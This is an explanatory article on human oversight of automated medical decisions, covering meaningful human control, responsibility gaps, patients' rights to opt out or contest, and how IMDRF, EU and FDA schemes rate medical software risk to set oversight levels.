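# Human oversight of automated medical decisions and the patient's right to opt out

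## What meaningful human control and opting out mean in medicine

Human oversight of automated medical decisions is any arrangement in which people approve, monitor, correct or stop software used in a patient's care. An automated medical decision is a diagnosis, triage category, treatment, prescription or ruling on insurance coverage that software makes wholly or largely by itself. The subject draws on the ethics of autonomous machines, which concerns what people need to stay in control of them, and on medical ethics and data protection law, which concern what patients may demand. This includes the right to opt out, which means refusing in advance to have software make or contribute to a decision.

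A hypothetical patient, a woman of sixty, has high blood pressure and a cough that will not clear. Software analyzes her chest scan and finds nothing, and a radiologist signs the report. Another program renews her blood pressure prescription overnight, and nobody at the clinic sees the request. When her doctor orders a more detailed scan, her insurer's software recommends refusing to pay for it, and an employee who handles several hundred such cases a day confirms the refusal with a click.

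Whether a person was present when a medical decision was made is a poor guide to who controlled it. The radiologist's name is on the report, but whether he made the diagnosis depends on things a signature does not show, such as whether he opened the images and had time to study them. No person decided on the prescription renewal, although people had decided earlier which drugs the program could renew and which blood pressure readings should stop it. In the insurance case, a person pressed the button, but she may have seen almost nothing of the patient's record.

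### From weapons to a theory of control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arms control. The British government had told Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control, but its Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be a small technical step and could be lawful. Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit harm from weapons, pointed out this mismatch in its policy paper *Killer Robots* (2013). Somebody always sets some parameters of a machine's mission, so a promise of human control rules out very little. Article 36 asked for meaningful control over each attack and set minimum requirements. The operator needs adequate information about the target, the setting and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who weigh the information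 and carry out the attack must be accountable for the results. In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction does not count as meaningful control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with putting meaningful human control at the centre of the weapons debate. Just Security, a law and security forum, grouped its supporters' worries into a gap in accountability, the off-loading of moral responsibility for killing, and weapons that run out of control. As the phrase spread, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each use of it. The same ambiguity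 affects medicine, where a hospital may control which software it buys but have no control over what that software does to an individual patient.

In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference gave a group of experts two more years to draft a text, whose legal force is still undecided. The International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

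The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) got further in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from the literature on free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had worked out what kind of control over their actions makes people responsible for them. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the process behind an action must respond to reasons, meaning that in a fair range of situations, a strong enough reason to act differently would lead the person to do so. Someone in the grip of a phobia fails this test. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine and the people around it as one such process, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

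Tracking is the condition that the people and machines, taken together, respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. "Respond" is meant in a strict sense adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which the output would have been different if the facts had been different. A system can have a good record and still fail this condition. For example, an image classifier separated wolves from huskies correctly, but did so by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

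Tracing requires that the system's conduct be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it. That same person must be able to understand what the system can do and what its use may cause, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account. Responsibility may trace back to an earlier moment, as it does with a drunk driver who was incapable at the time of the crash but chose to drink.

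Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. Some participants in the weapons debate insisted on a human decision shortly before every attack, while others thought proper planning beforehand could be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control from a distance in time and space, but they doubt that existing military procedures ensure it, because a commander can follow every step and still misjudge what the weapon can do. Control also does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of it and therefore culpable.

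### The two conditions applied to a diagnostic system

For example, most of the work of checking the software that read the imagined patient's chest scan happens long before the scan.

For the tracking condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, and leave each field to say whose reasons count. Here the patient wants a cancer found while doctors can still treat it, but also wants to avoid a needless biopsy. The hospital has a limited number of follow-up scans. A lower threshold for flagging a shadow finds more cancers but sends more healthy people for biopsies, so somebody has to choose the threshold. If nobody at the hospital can explain who chose it or why, it is doubtful that the system meets the tracking condition.

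The next step is to vary the facts and ask whether the software would flag this patient's scan if she had a tumour and leave it unmarked if she had none. It has to do so across the scanners, ages and other illnesses that the hospital sees. If most of the tumour scans in the training data came from one cancer centre's machine, the software could score well by detecting traces of that machine and miss tumours in scans from other machines. Those traces would be the equivalent of the snow in the earlier example. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for probabilistic systems and ask only for a level of reliability that is reasonable for the purpose.

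The relevant reasons can also vary while the image stays the same. An old operation might explain the shadow on the lung, or the patient might have told her doctor that she would refuse surgery whatever the scan shows. The software receives neither fact. The tracking condition can still be met if the radiologist or the doctor supplies what is missing, but they can do this only if the finding reaches them in a form they can still change. They lose that chance when a hospital sends the software's output straight into the surgical booking system.

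Tracing means following the chain of people. The engineer knows that the software does badly on scarred lungs, but she assumes that radiologists will catch those errors and does not consider a missed tumour her responsibility. The radiologist knows that the patient will hold him responsible, but nobody has told him about the software's weakness on scarred lungs. Together they have the understanding that the condition requires, but neither has all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap.

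The hospital can fix this without changing the software. It can train the radiologist on the known failures, appoint a physician who understands the software and answers for its use, or stop using the software on patients with scarred lungs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that self-driving cars that are unsafe around cyclists may still be under control if the road layout keeps cyclists away from them.

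The term "responsibility gap" predates this theory. Andreas Matthias introduced it in 2004 for machines that learn, because responsibility requires knowledge and control, and nobody can fully predict or control such machines. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem into four gaps. A gap in culpability occurs when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A gap in moral accountability occurs when people cannot explain their own conduct to one another, and the paper's example is a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for her diagnosis. A gap in public accountability occurs when officials rely on systems, often from private firms, that citizens cannot scrutinise. A gap in active responsibility occurs earlier than the others, when the people who build or use a system are unaware of their duty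 to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a responsibility gap does not require learning software, because large organisations have always produced such gaps by dividing decisions among many people. Even if the insurer's program ran on a printed list of rules, the employee, her manager and the vendor could each still have a good excuse. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose that the parties share responsibility when a healthcare system is opaque.

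### From the doctor's control to the patient's knowledge

Holding a weapon back until a human approves its use usually harms nobody in the meantime, but delaying a medical treatment may harm the patient. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* that individual preferences also matter in medicine in a way they do not in targeting. In their literature review, they found that some writers on surgical robots accept that human control may have to give way in some emergencies for the patient's own good.

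Ethicists first applied the concept to clinical decision support, meaning software that offers clinicians a diagnosis, a prediction or a recommended treatment. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, summarise an early proposal that the law should ensure some human is accountable, that patients should have a say in how data are used, and that clinicians should have the authority to judge when to defer to a recommendation and when to depart from it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio find this sensible but too general, because it gives no way to tell whether the clinicians using a particular system control it.

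Hille and colleagues examined 42 health-related publications from 2016 to 2021 that used the term "meaningful human control". Only eight mentioned tracking or tracing, and 28 gave the concept no more than a paragraph or two. The publications named clinicians as the people who should be in control 25 times, and patients five times. Hille and colleagues concluded that the health field had no robust concept of meaningful human control, and warned that the phrase could become a label that makes a system look acceptable without anyone having asked whether its use is justified.

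Pozzi and Santoni de Sio think that giving patients a small role is a flaw in the control itself. A system that must respond to the relevant reasons has to receive them, and only the patient can supply some of them. Their example is NarxCare, a US program that gives clinicians and pharmacists a score for a patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker has not fully disclosed what goes into the score. According to the legal analysis they rely on, the inputs include a criminal record, a history of sexual assault and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy, though people in rural areas travel far for any care. They retell the story of a woman with endometriosis whom a hospital discharged because of a high score, without giving her a chance to explain herself. The record behind the score turned out to include medicine for her pet.

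A doctor was present throughout and could in principle ignore the score. But a doctor who prescribes opioids against a high score risks legal liability and even the loss of a licence, so this freedom was limited. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe how clinicians then treat the patient as a source of data and stop listening to her as someone who knows things. After enough dismissals, she may lose confidence in her own account, or keep quiet because she expects nobody to believe it. Surveyed clinicians did report declining to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles, unless the condition was acute and verifiable, but the claim that scores lead patients to silence themselves is an inference from other settings. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also concede that a patient's testimony may matter much less in radiology than in the treatment of pain.

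Other writers keep the clinician at the centre. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, set five requirements for meaningful human control in care: the primacy of clinical judgement, a ban on forced automation, traceable and explainable outputs, transparency towards patients, and the retention of clinical authority. Most of these protect the doctor's freedom to decide. Patients would receive information but no say in the decision.

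### Three forms of oversight

In practice, oversight takes one of three forms, which differ in when a person acts. In review before action, which engineers often call "human in the loop", a person approves each output before it takes effect. The radiologist's signature is an example. In supervision with intervention, or "human on the loop", the system acts while a person monitors it and can step in, as when a nurse watches a pump that adjusts a patient's insulin. In audit after action, the system acts alone, and people later check all of its decisions or a sample. The clinic could oversee its overnight renewals this way by having a pharmacist check fifty of them every Friday.

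One system can move between these forms. In the work on surgical robots that Hille and colleagues reviewed, the surgeon directs every movement of a simple robot. With a more autonomous robot, the surgeon may only choose among the strategies it generates and monitor the result.

Judged by tracking and tracing, review before action does not always give more control than the other forms. A pharmacist who audits renewals, understands how the program fails and has the power to suspend it may satisfy the tracing condition better than an insurance employee who approves every denial unread. But an audit that discovers a wrong renewal a week later has not protected that patient. Speed can also make supervision ineffective. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) observes that involving a person does not make that person effective, particularly when the system works at a pace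 and scale far beyond human capabilities. Article 36 had earlier argued that control over weapons stops being meaningful once a machine carries out many attacks that each need separate and timely thought. The same doubt applies to review before action when a reviewer faces several hundred insurance claims a day.

### Four claims a patient may make

Apart from what institutions arrange, a patient may have any of four claims of her own, which people often treat as a single right to a human decision. The first is to be told that software took part. The second is to refuse its use beforehand, which is the opt-out. The third is to get human review afterwards, in which a competent person reconsiders the decision and has the power to change it. The fourth is to contest the result by presenting her own facts and arguments and receiving an answer that addresses them.

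A patient can have one of these rights without the others. A hospital may say on its website that software reads every chest scan, but offer no other way of having one read. A right to refuse is of little use to a patient who doesn't know that software is involved. And opting out gives a patient no special right to have the doctor's decision reviewed if it is wrong.

Review and contestation are the easiest to confuse. An insurer can have a physician re-examine the denied scan, with full power to reverse the denial, without showing the patient the grounds or letting her add to the file. It can also let her submit corrections but run them through the same program, so that she contests the result without any person reviewing it. The woman with the pet's medicine on her record had a doctor in front of her but no way to dispute the score. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection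 Regulation combines several of these claims, but only for decisions in which no person has meaningful involvement.

The scope of an opt-out is also ambiguous. A patient may object to software making the decision or to its contributing anything at all, and a hospital may be able to honour only the narrower objection. Refusal can also put her at medical risk. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that a clinician fails professionally by declining, without justification, to use a tool that the evidence shows reduces errors in a task. A patient doesn't have to justify refusing such a tool, but she runs the same medical risk.

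### When a person makes the decision worse

The demand for oversight and most of the patient's claims are based on the assumption that having a person in the process improves the decision. That is sometimes true, but a person may also leave the decision unchanged or make it worse.

A little arithmetic shows why. A reviewer changes the outcome only through an override, that is, by rejecting or altering the system's output. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review then changes the share of correct decisions by

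*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *w*.

Suppose a system errs in 10% of cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93.2%. If the system errs in only 1% of cases and the reviewer's rates stay the same, accuracy falls by about 1.5 percentage points, because there are few errors to catch and many correct outputs to spoil. A reviewer who approves every output has no effect on accuracy. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but in medicine some matter more than others. Catching one missed tumour may be worth several unnecessary follow-up scans, so a reviewer could lower overall accuracy and still benefit patients.

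Software also changes how reviewers work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, reduces the share of errors that reviewers correct. Omeljančiuk and colleagues report work by Rosenbacke and others which found that clinicians tended to accept a system's output uncritically when it confirmed their first impression. This led to "false confirmation" errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on the accuracy of the clinician and the system. Displaying the reasoning behind the output did not meaningfully reduce the tendency.

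## Rating the risk of an automated medical decision

The more a wrong output could harm the patient, the more a reviewer's failure to catch it matters. An application's risk level is a rating of how severe, likely, reversible and detectable its errors are. This rating has to come before the choice of oversight, or the reasoning can become circular. For example, a hospital may rate its chest scan software as low risk because a radiologist checks every result, and then allow the radiologist only thirty seconds per scan because the risk is low. To avoid this, the first rating should assume that nobody checks the output.

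Regulators rate risk mainly to decide how much proof a manufacturer must supply before selling a product, whereas a hospital has to decide how to supervise that product. Regulators' schemes are still a sensible place to start, because they require the user to state what the software is for and what could go wrong.

### The device regulators' matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, proposed a way to rate medical software in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The rating depends on how serious the patient's situation is and how far the software's output determines what happens next.

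A situation is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration in health. It is serious when the disease progresses at a moderate pace and is often curable, but accuracy matters for avoiding an unnecessary intervention such as a biopsy, or timely treatment matters for avoiding irreversible harm. It is non-serious when the disease progresses slowly and predictably, and minor treatment can manage it.

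Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It "drives clinical management" if the output helps guide the next test or treatment, for example by flagging early signs of a disease. It "informs clinical management" if the output will not trigger any action in the near term. Combining the two scales gives four categories, and category IV has the highest impact.

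| Role of the software's output | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs clinical management | I | I | II |
| Drives clinical management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

IMDRF's category IV includes software that analyzes brain images to tell a stroke caused by a clot from one caused by bleeding, because doctors must quickly choose the right treatment. It also includes software that diagnoses a skin lesion as malignant or benign. Software that only photographs a lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement what the clinician already knows, is in category III. A program that stores blood pressure readings for later review is in category I. Software meant for several situations takes the highest category that applies. IMDRF treats a serious situation as critical if lay people will use the software without professional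 support.

The skin lesion example shows that the matrix already assigns a lower risk when a human is involved. That is reasonable if the clinician weighs the output against other information. However, the manufacturer's statement of intended use determines the row, and a busy clinic may treat the output as a diagnosis even if the manufacturer sold the product as an aid. Anyone using the matrix to choose oversight should therefore pick the row that matches how their own clinic uses the output.

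IMDRF listed more than a dozen other factors that affect patient safety, including how much users depend on the output, whether they can detect errors and how strong the clinical evidence is. These factors affect the category only to the extent that the two scales already reflect them. The framework also excludes software that controls hardware such as an insulin pump, and IMDRF stressed that it was not a regulatory classification. IMDRF (2025) built on the matrix with a document that links particular software features to risks.

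### Rule 11 and the European device classes

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. A separate part of the rule covers software that monitors physiological processes. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Software under the medical devices regulations*, official guidance limits that part to software that only monitors. All other software is in class I. Manufacturers can certify most class I products themselves, but products in class IIa and above must involve an independent certifier, called a notified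 body.

Read literally, Rule 11 classifies software by how bad the outcome could be, regardless of how likely it is. Almost any medical decision could, in rare cases, contribute to a death. The consultancy Cite Medical objects in *Using the IMDRF Classification to Apply Rule 11* that software for calculating doses of certain cancer drugs would probably move from class I to class III.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of the member states, softened the rule in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). A table in the guidance converts the categories of the IMDRF matrix into European classes. Category IV becomes class III, category III becomes class IIb, and the two lower categories become class IIa. The guidance, which MDCG revised in June 2025, is not legally binding, and Cite Medical doubts that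 everyone will interpret it the same way. The same program can therefore be in class IIa under the table and class III under the wording of the rule.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bases its risk rating of medical software on medical device law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device requires third-party assessment. AI software in class IIa or above is therefore high-risk, while most class I software is not. The Act does not distinguish levels of risk within the high-risk category.

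In June 2026 the European Parliament and then the Council gave final approval to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Medical devices stay in Section A of Annex I, the list of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. Only machinery moved to Section B, where the sector's own law is to take over those requirements.

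The main change for medical devices is that the EU AI Act's high-risk duties now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. From then on, manufacturers must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of their data, document the system, keep logs, test its accuracy and security, and design it so that people can oversee it, as Article 14 requires. Hospitals that use the system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it performs. The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to the uses listed separately in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and health insurance pricing.

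Some of these duties may be narrowed before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must adopt secondary legislation specifying where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that the matching duties in the AI Act can be limited. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the design requirement for human oversight, but not the hospital's own duties in Article 26. Any limits must not reduce the overall level of protection.

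Products already on the market get a further exemption. If a manufacturer lawfully sells even one unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hospital buying scan-reading software in 2029 should therefore ask when that model first went on sale, because it cannot tell from the "high-risk" label alone which duties the manufacturer has met.

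A different law could still change how medical AI is regulated. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (Taylor Wessing, 2026) cites a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would make the device regulations the primary framework for medical AI. Meanwhile, device law continues to apply in full. The AI Act already requires manufacturers and hospitals to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the amendments make clear that they need not guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

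### Decision support that the FDA leaves unregulated

In the United States, the first question is whether software is a medical device. Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which software the agency considers excluded. The FDA published the guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January.

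Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a stream of glucose readings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
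4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion matters because the exemption replaces the regulator's check with the clinician's. If the FDA has not examined a program, the clinician using it may be the last person able to catch its errors, and can do so only by seeing what information the program used and how it reached its recommendation. The FDA therefore recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and show which of a patient's data were missing or unexpected.

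One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It uses the written report and the patient's record, not the image, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The clinician has enough time to consider the suggestions. The program is still a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the datasets or the variables that most influenced a recommendation. Without this information, the clinician cannot tell whether the training data included patients like her own, however large the dataset is.

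Software that supports urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act urgently has no time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead the clinician to follow bad advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from a few standard measurements can therefore be exempt from FDA oversight, but one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours cannot. The National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could cover many situations in health care.

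The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single answer. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The law firm Covington did not consider the revision a fundamental deregulatory shift (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

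Software that falls outside the device definition can still be risky. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient can be exempt if it shows the oncologist the studies behind the ranking, yet it would be in IMDRF category III because it guides treatment in a critical situation. The fourth criterion also concerns what the developer intends and discloses, but a clinician with every document available may still accept the first suggestion, as work by Rosenbacke and others suggests.

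The FDA may soon rate some software differently. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). This is not yet policy, but the agency aims to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

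### Factors that the legal classes capture poorly

Five facts about a use can change its risk without changing its legal class.

Whether harm can be reversed depends on the action that follows the output as well as on the disease. A false alarm on a scan may lead to a second scan and an anxious week for the patient, or to an irreversible operation. Rule 11 mentions irreversible harm only as the worst outcome a decision could have. Its criteria do not include how many steps lie between the output and that outcome, or whether somebody could stop the process at one of them.

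The time before harm is the period in which a person could still correct the error. This may be less than an hour for a wrong insulin dose and a year for a missed cancer. Extra time helps only if something reveals the error, though IMDRF assumes that users can detect wrong recommendations when there is no urgency.

When screening software wrongly flags a healthy person, a follow-up examination usually exposes the mistake. But if the software wrongly clears a sick person, nobody examines her again until the next screening or the first symptoms. Missed cases and false alarms from the same program therefore need separate ratings rather than a single accuracy figure, which does not distinguish between them.

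The IMDRF matrix accounts for whether the intended patients are fragile with respect to the disease, but not for other kinds of vulnerability. Patients who have no regular doctor, or who cannot describe their symptoms in the clinic's language, are less likely to get an error corrected. Errors are also more likely for patients unlike those in the training data.

The last factor is the number of patients exposed to one fault. A careless doctor harms only his own patients, and another doctor will usually make different mistakes, but a software fault recurs in every copy, and an update can introduce it everywhere overnight. IMDRF acknowledged that copies of software spread widely and often beyond the manufacturer's control, but it does not place software in a higher category for having more users.

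A rough calculation can include this. Suppose a program makes *n* decisions a year, of which a share *e* are wrong. Somebody catches a share *d* of these errors in time, and a share *h* of the rest cause serious harm. The expected number of patients seriously harmed is

*n* × *e* × (1 − *d*) × *h*.

In an invented example, a program renews a million prescriptions a year, and 0.1% of its decisions are wrong. If somebody catches half of the errors and 2% of the rest do serious harm, the program seriously harms ten people a year. A sepsis alert also seriously harms ten people if it assesses 10,000 patients and errs in 2% of cases, somebody catches 80% of the errors, and a quarter of the rest do serious harm. The risk to each patient is a hundred times higher with the sepsis alert, but a health service that looked only at individual risk would overlook half of the total harm. For the first rating,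 which assumes that nobody checks the output, *d* should include only errors that would be noticed without a reviewer, such as those that cause early symptoms.

### Five uses side by side

The next table applies the official schemes to five uses. Retinal screening here means checking photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. A sepsis alert warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to an infection. IMDRF itself rated only the insulin calculator. The other IMDRF categories are based on its definitions, and the European classes are based on MDCG's table.

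| Use | IMDRF category | EU device class | FDA position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a blood pressure drug | II if the software decides, I if it advises a clinician | IIa | Can be exempt if it advises a clinician; fails the criteria if it decides |
| Retinal screening | III if the software diagnoses, II if it assists | IIb or IIa | Device, because it analyzes images |
| Reading mammograms | IV if the software diagnoses, III if it assists | III or IIb | Device, because it analyzes images |
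| Calculating an insulin dose | II | IIa | Device, because patients use it and the decision is time-critical |
| Sepsis alert | III | IIb | Device, because the alarm supports a time-critical decision |

The schemes differ most on insulin dose calculators. IMDRF put the calculator in category II because it considered the condition not normally time-critical, while the FDA treats the same calculation as time-critical. IMDRF's rule about lay users would raise the calculator to category III if patients use it without professional support. On a literal reading of Rule 11, the calculator belongs in class III because an insulin overdose can kill. Software that controls a pump directly falls outside the IMDRF matrix, and a separate European rule puts such closed-loop systems in class III.

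The United States and Europe also differ on whether it matters who acts, as software for blood pressure drugs shows. In the United States, a program that matches a patient to the hypertension guidelines for her doctor can be exempt. If the program renews the prescription itself, as in a Utah programme, the exemption does not fit because the program no longer supports a professional's decision. In Europe, MDCG's table puts both versions in class IIa. The AI Act may not apply to either version if the program only carries out rules that people wrote, although a wrong renewal is just as dangerous when it comes from a simple rule.

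Monitoring software also gets inconsistent ratings. IMDRF's examples for category I include a program that detects a racing heart and signs of respiratory infection in elderly patients with several chronic illnesses, and tells their caregivers. The FDA, by contrast, regulates software that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating, and considers that decision time-critical. The AI Act treats all five uses the same if they involve AI and are in class IIa or above.

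Adding the five context factors makes the rating more useful. The risk levels in the last column are judgements and assume that no human checks the output before it takes effect.

| Use | Can the harm be undone? | Time before harm | Would anyone notice the error? | Especially vulnerable patients | Exposed to one fault | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a blood pressure drug | Usually | Often weeks or months | Often not, without a blood test or a blood pressure reading | Pregnant patients, people with kidney disease | Potentially millions | Low if stable, otherwise medium |
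| Retinal screening | Lost sight is often permanent | Months or years | Rarely before the next screening | People with no other eye care | A whole screening programme | Medium |
| Reading mammograms | A delayed cancer may become incurable | Months or years | False alarms usually, missed cancers rarely | Women at high risk of breast cancer | A whole screening programme | High |
| Insulin dosing | Not always; severe low blood sugar can kill | Minutes or hours | Often, but less reliably during sleep | Children, people who do not feel low blood sugar | Every user of that version | High |
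| Sepsis alert | Organ damage can be permanent | Hours | Only if staff spot the illness themselves | Most of the patients it monitors | Every monitored patient | High |

Automated mammogram reading and insulin dosing get the same risk level for nearly opposite reasons. A wrong insulin dose acts fast, but the patient often feels its effects or hears an alarm from her glucose monitor. A missed breast cancer leaves plenty of time to act, but usually nobody knows about it. Disease missed in retinal screening also usually goes unnoticed, but the screening rates lower because the damage usually develops slowly enough for a later screening to find it before the patient loses her sight. This reasoning does not apply to a patient who already has advanced damage or is unlikely to come back.

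The risk rating of sepsis alert software depends on what staff do when no alert appears. If nurses still examine patients as often as they did before the hospital installed the software, a case it misses leaves the patient no worse off. If they examine patients less often because they take the lack of an alert to mean the patient is fine, a missed case can delay treatment by hours. A hospital can check for this by comparing how often nurses examined patients before and after installation.

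The risk rating for the same product can also differ between patients. Renewing a long-standing prescription for a sixty-year-old woman with high blood pressure is low-risk if her readings and kidney tests are recent and normal. Renewing one for a younger woman who has become pregnant is riskier, because some common blood pressure drugs can injure a fetus. A program that has no data on pregnancy cannot distinguish the two cases.

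## Choosing how much human oversight each risk level needs

A risk level describes how much harm a program could do if nobody checked it, but not which kind of check would prevent that harm. A hospital that has rated its mammogram software as high-risk still has to decide whether a radiologist should approve each reading, monitor the software as it works, or audit its readings later. The choice depends on the risk level, how long the patient can safely wait, and how often reviewers are right when they overrule the software.

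### The case for each form of oversight

Only review before action lets a person stop any wrong output before it reaches the patient. Because a named professional reviews each decision, it is also easier to hold someone responsible, provided that person had the time and information to judge. But it takes staff time and causes delays. If pharmacists spent one minute on each of a million prescription renewals, they would need about 16,700 hours a year, roughly the full working time of ten pharmacists. They would have less time for patients with harder problems, and some patients would run out of tablets while waiting for their renewals.

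Under supervision with intervention, the system acts at once and one person can watch over many patients. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's distinction between a person "in the loop", as in review before action, without whom the process produces nothing, and a person "on the loop", as in supervision, who stands outside the process and can correct it. The difference matters most when that person is busy or asleep, because the patient has to wait under review before action, while the system carries on under supervision. Supervision therefore suits decisions where waiting is worse than an occasional error. Its weakness, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that it depends on vigilance, which decays, and on a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones.

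Audit after action costs the least per decision and delays nobody, so a clinic with few staff can serve more patients. It catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If a faulty update causes errors in 10% of renewals, the pharmacist who checks fifty renewals every Friday has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error in her first sample. If the error rate is 0.1%, her chance is about 5% a week, and she may go months without seeing an error. Whoever runs the audit bears responsibility and needs the power to suspend the program.

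A hospital can combine these forms of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a radiology example in which the radiologist overrides a wrong output and corrects the report, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many cases, and a governance committee can restrict the software to certain groups of patients. The radiologist protects the individual patient but would struggle to notice that the software does slightly worse on one brand of scanner. The safety officer can notice this, though usually too late for the first patients affected.

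### Schemes that tie oversight to risk

The American Medical Informatics Association's (AMIA) *Proposed Policy Positions* calls for more human oversight as the potential risk of harm rises, and most published schemes follow this rule. But AMIA also holds that a tool's risk depends on how closely humans supervise it, which is circular if risk is then used to set the level of supervision. Rating the tool first as if nobody reviewed its output avoids this problem. AMIA considers a clinician's check of the output insufficient, because clinicians have limited information during a visit and no training in how algorithms work. It also wants people with the right expertise to have a say in the tool's design, approval and later monitoring.

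*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) makes the rule more specific. It rates the output's influence compared with other evidence, and the consequences of a wrong decision, based on their severity, their probability and the chance of detecting the error in time. The two ratings combine into a grid of five risk levels, each with a matching form of oversight. Software that schedules appointments, for example, has medium influence and low consequences, so staff only need to monitor it and step in when something looks wrong.

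In *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose tiers for a single disease. *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives clinicians a traffic-light scheme that classes uses as green, yellow or red.

| Scheme | Lowest risk | Intermediate risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandikatla and Radeljić | Supervision with intervention | Review before action | A person decides and the software only advises |
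| Zhu and colleagues | Automation with audit logs and clinician override | A clinician confirms each output | A clinician is in command, with emergency routes |
| *From Algorithm to Bedside* | Standard professional review | Mandatory human review, local validation and monitoring | No use without formal evidence and governance |

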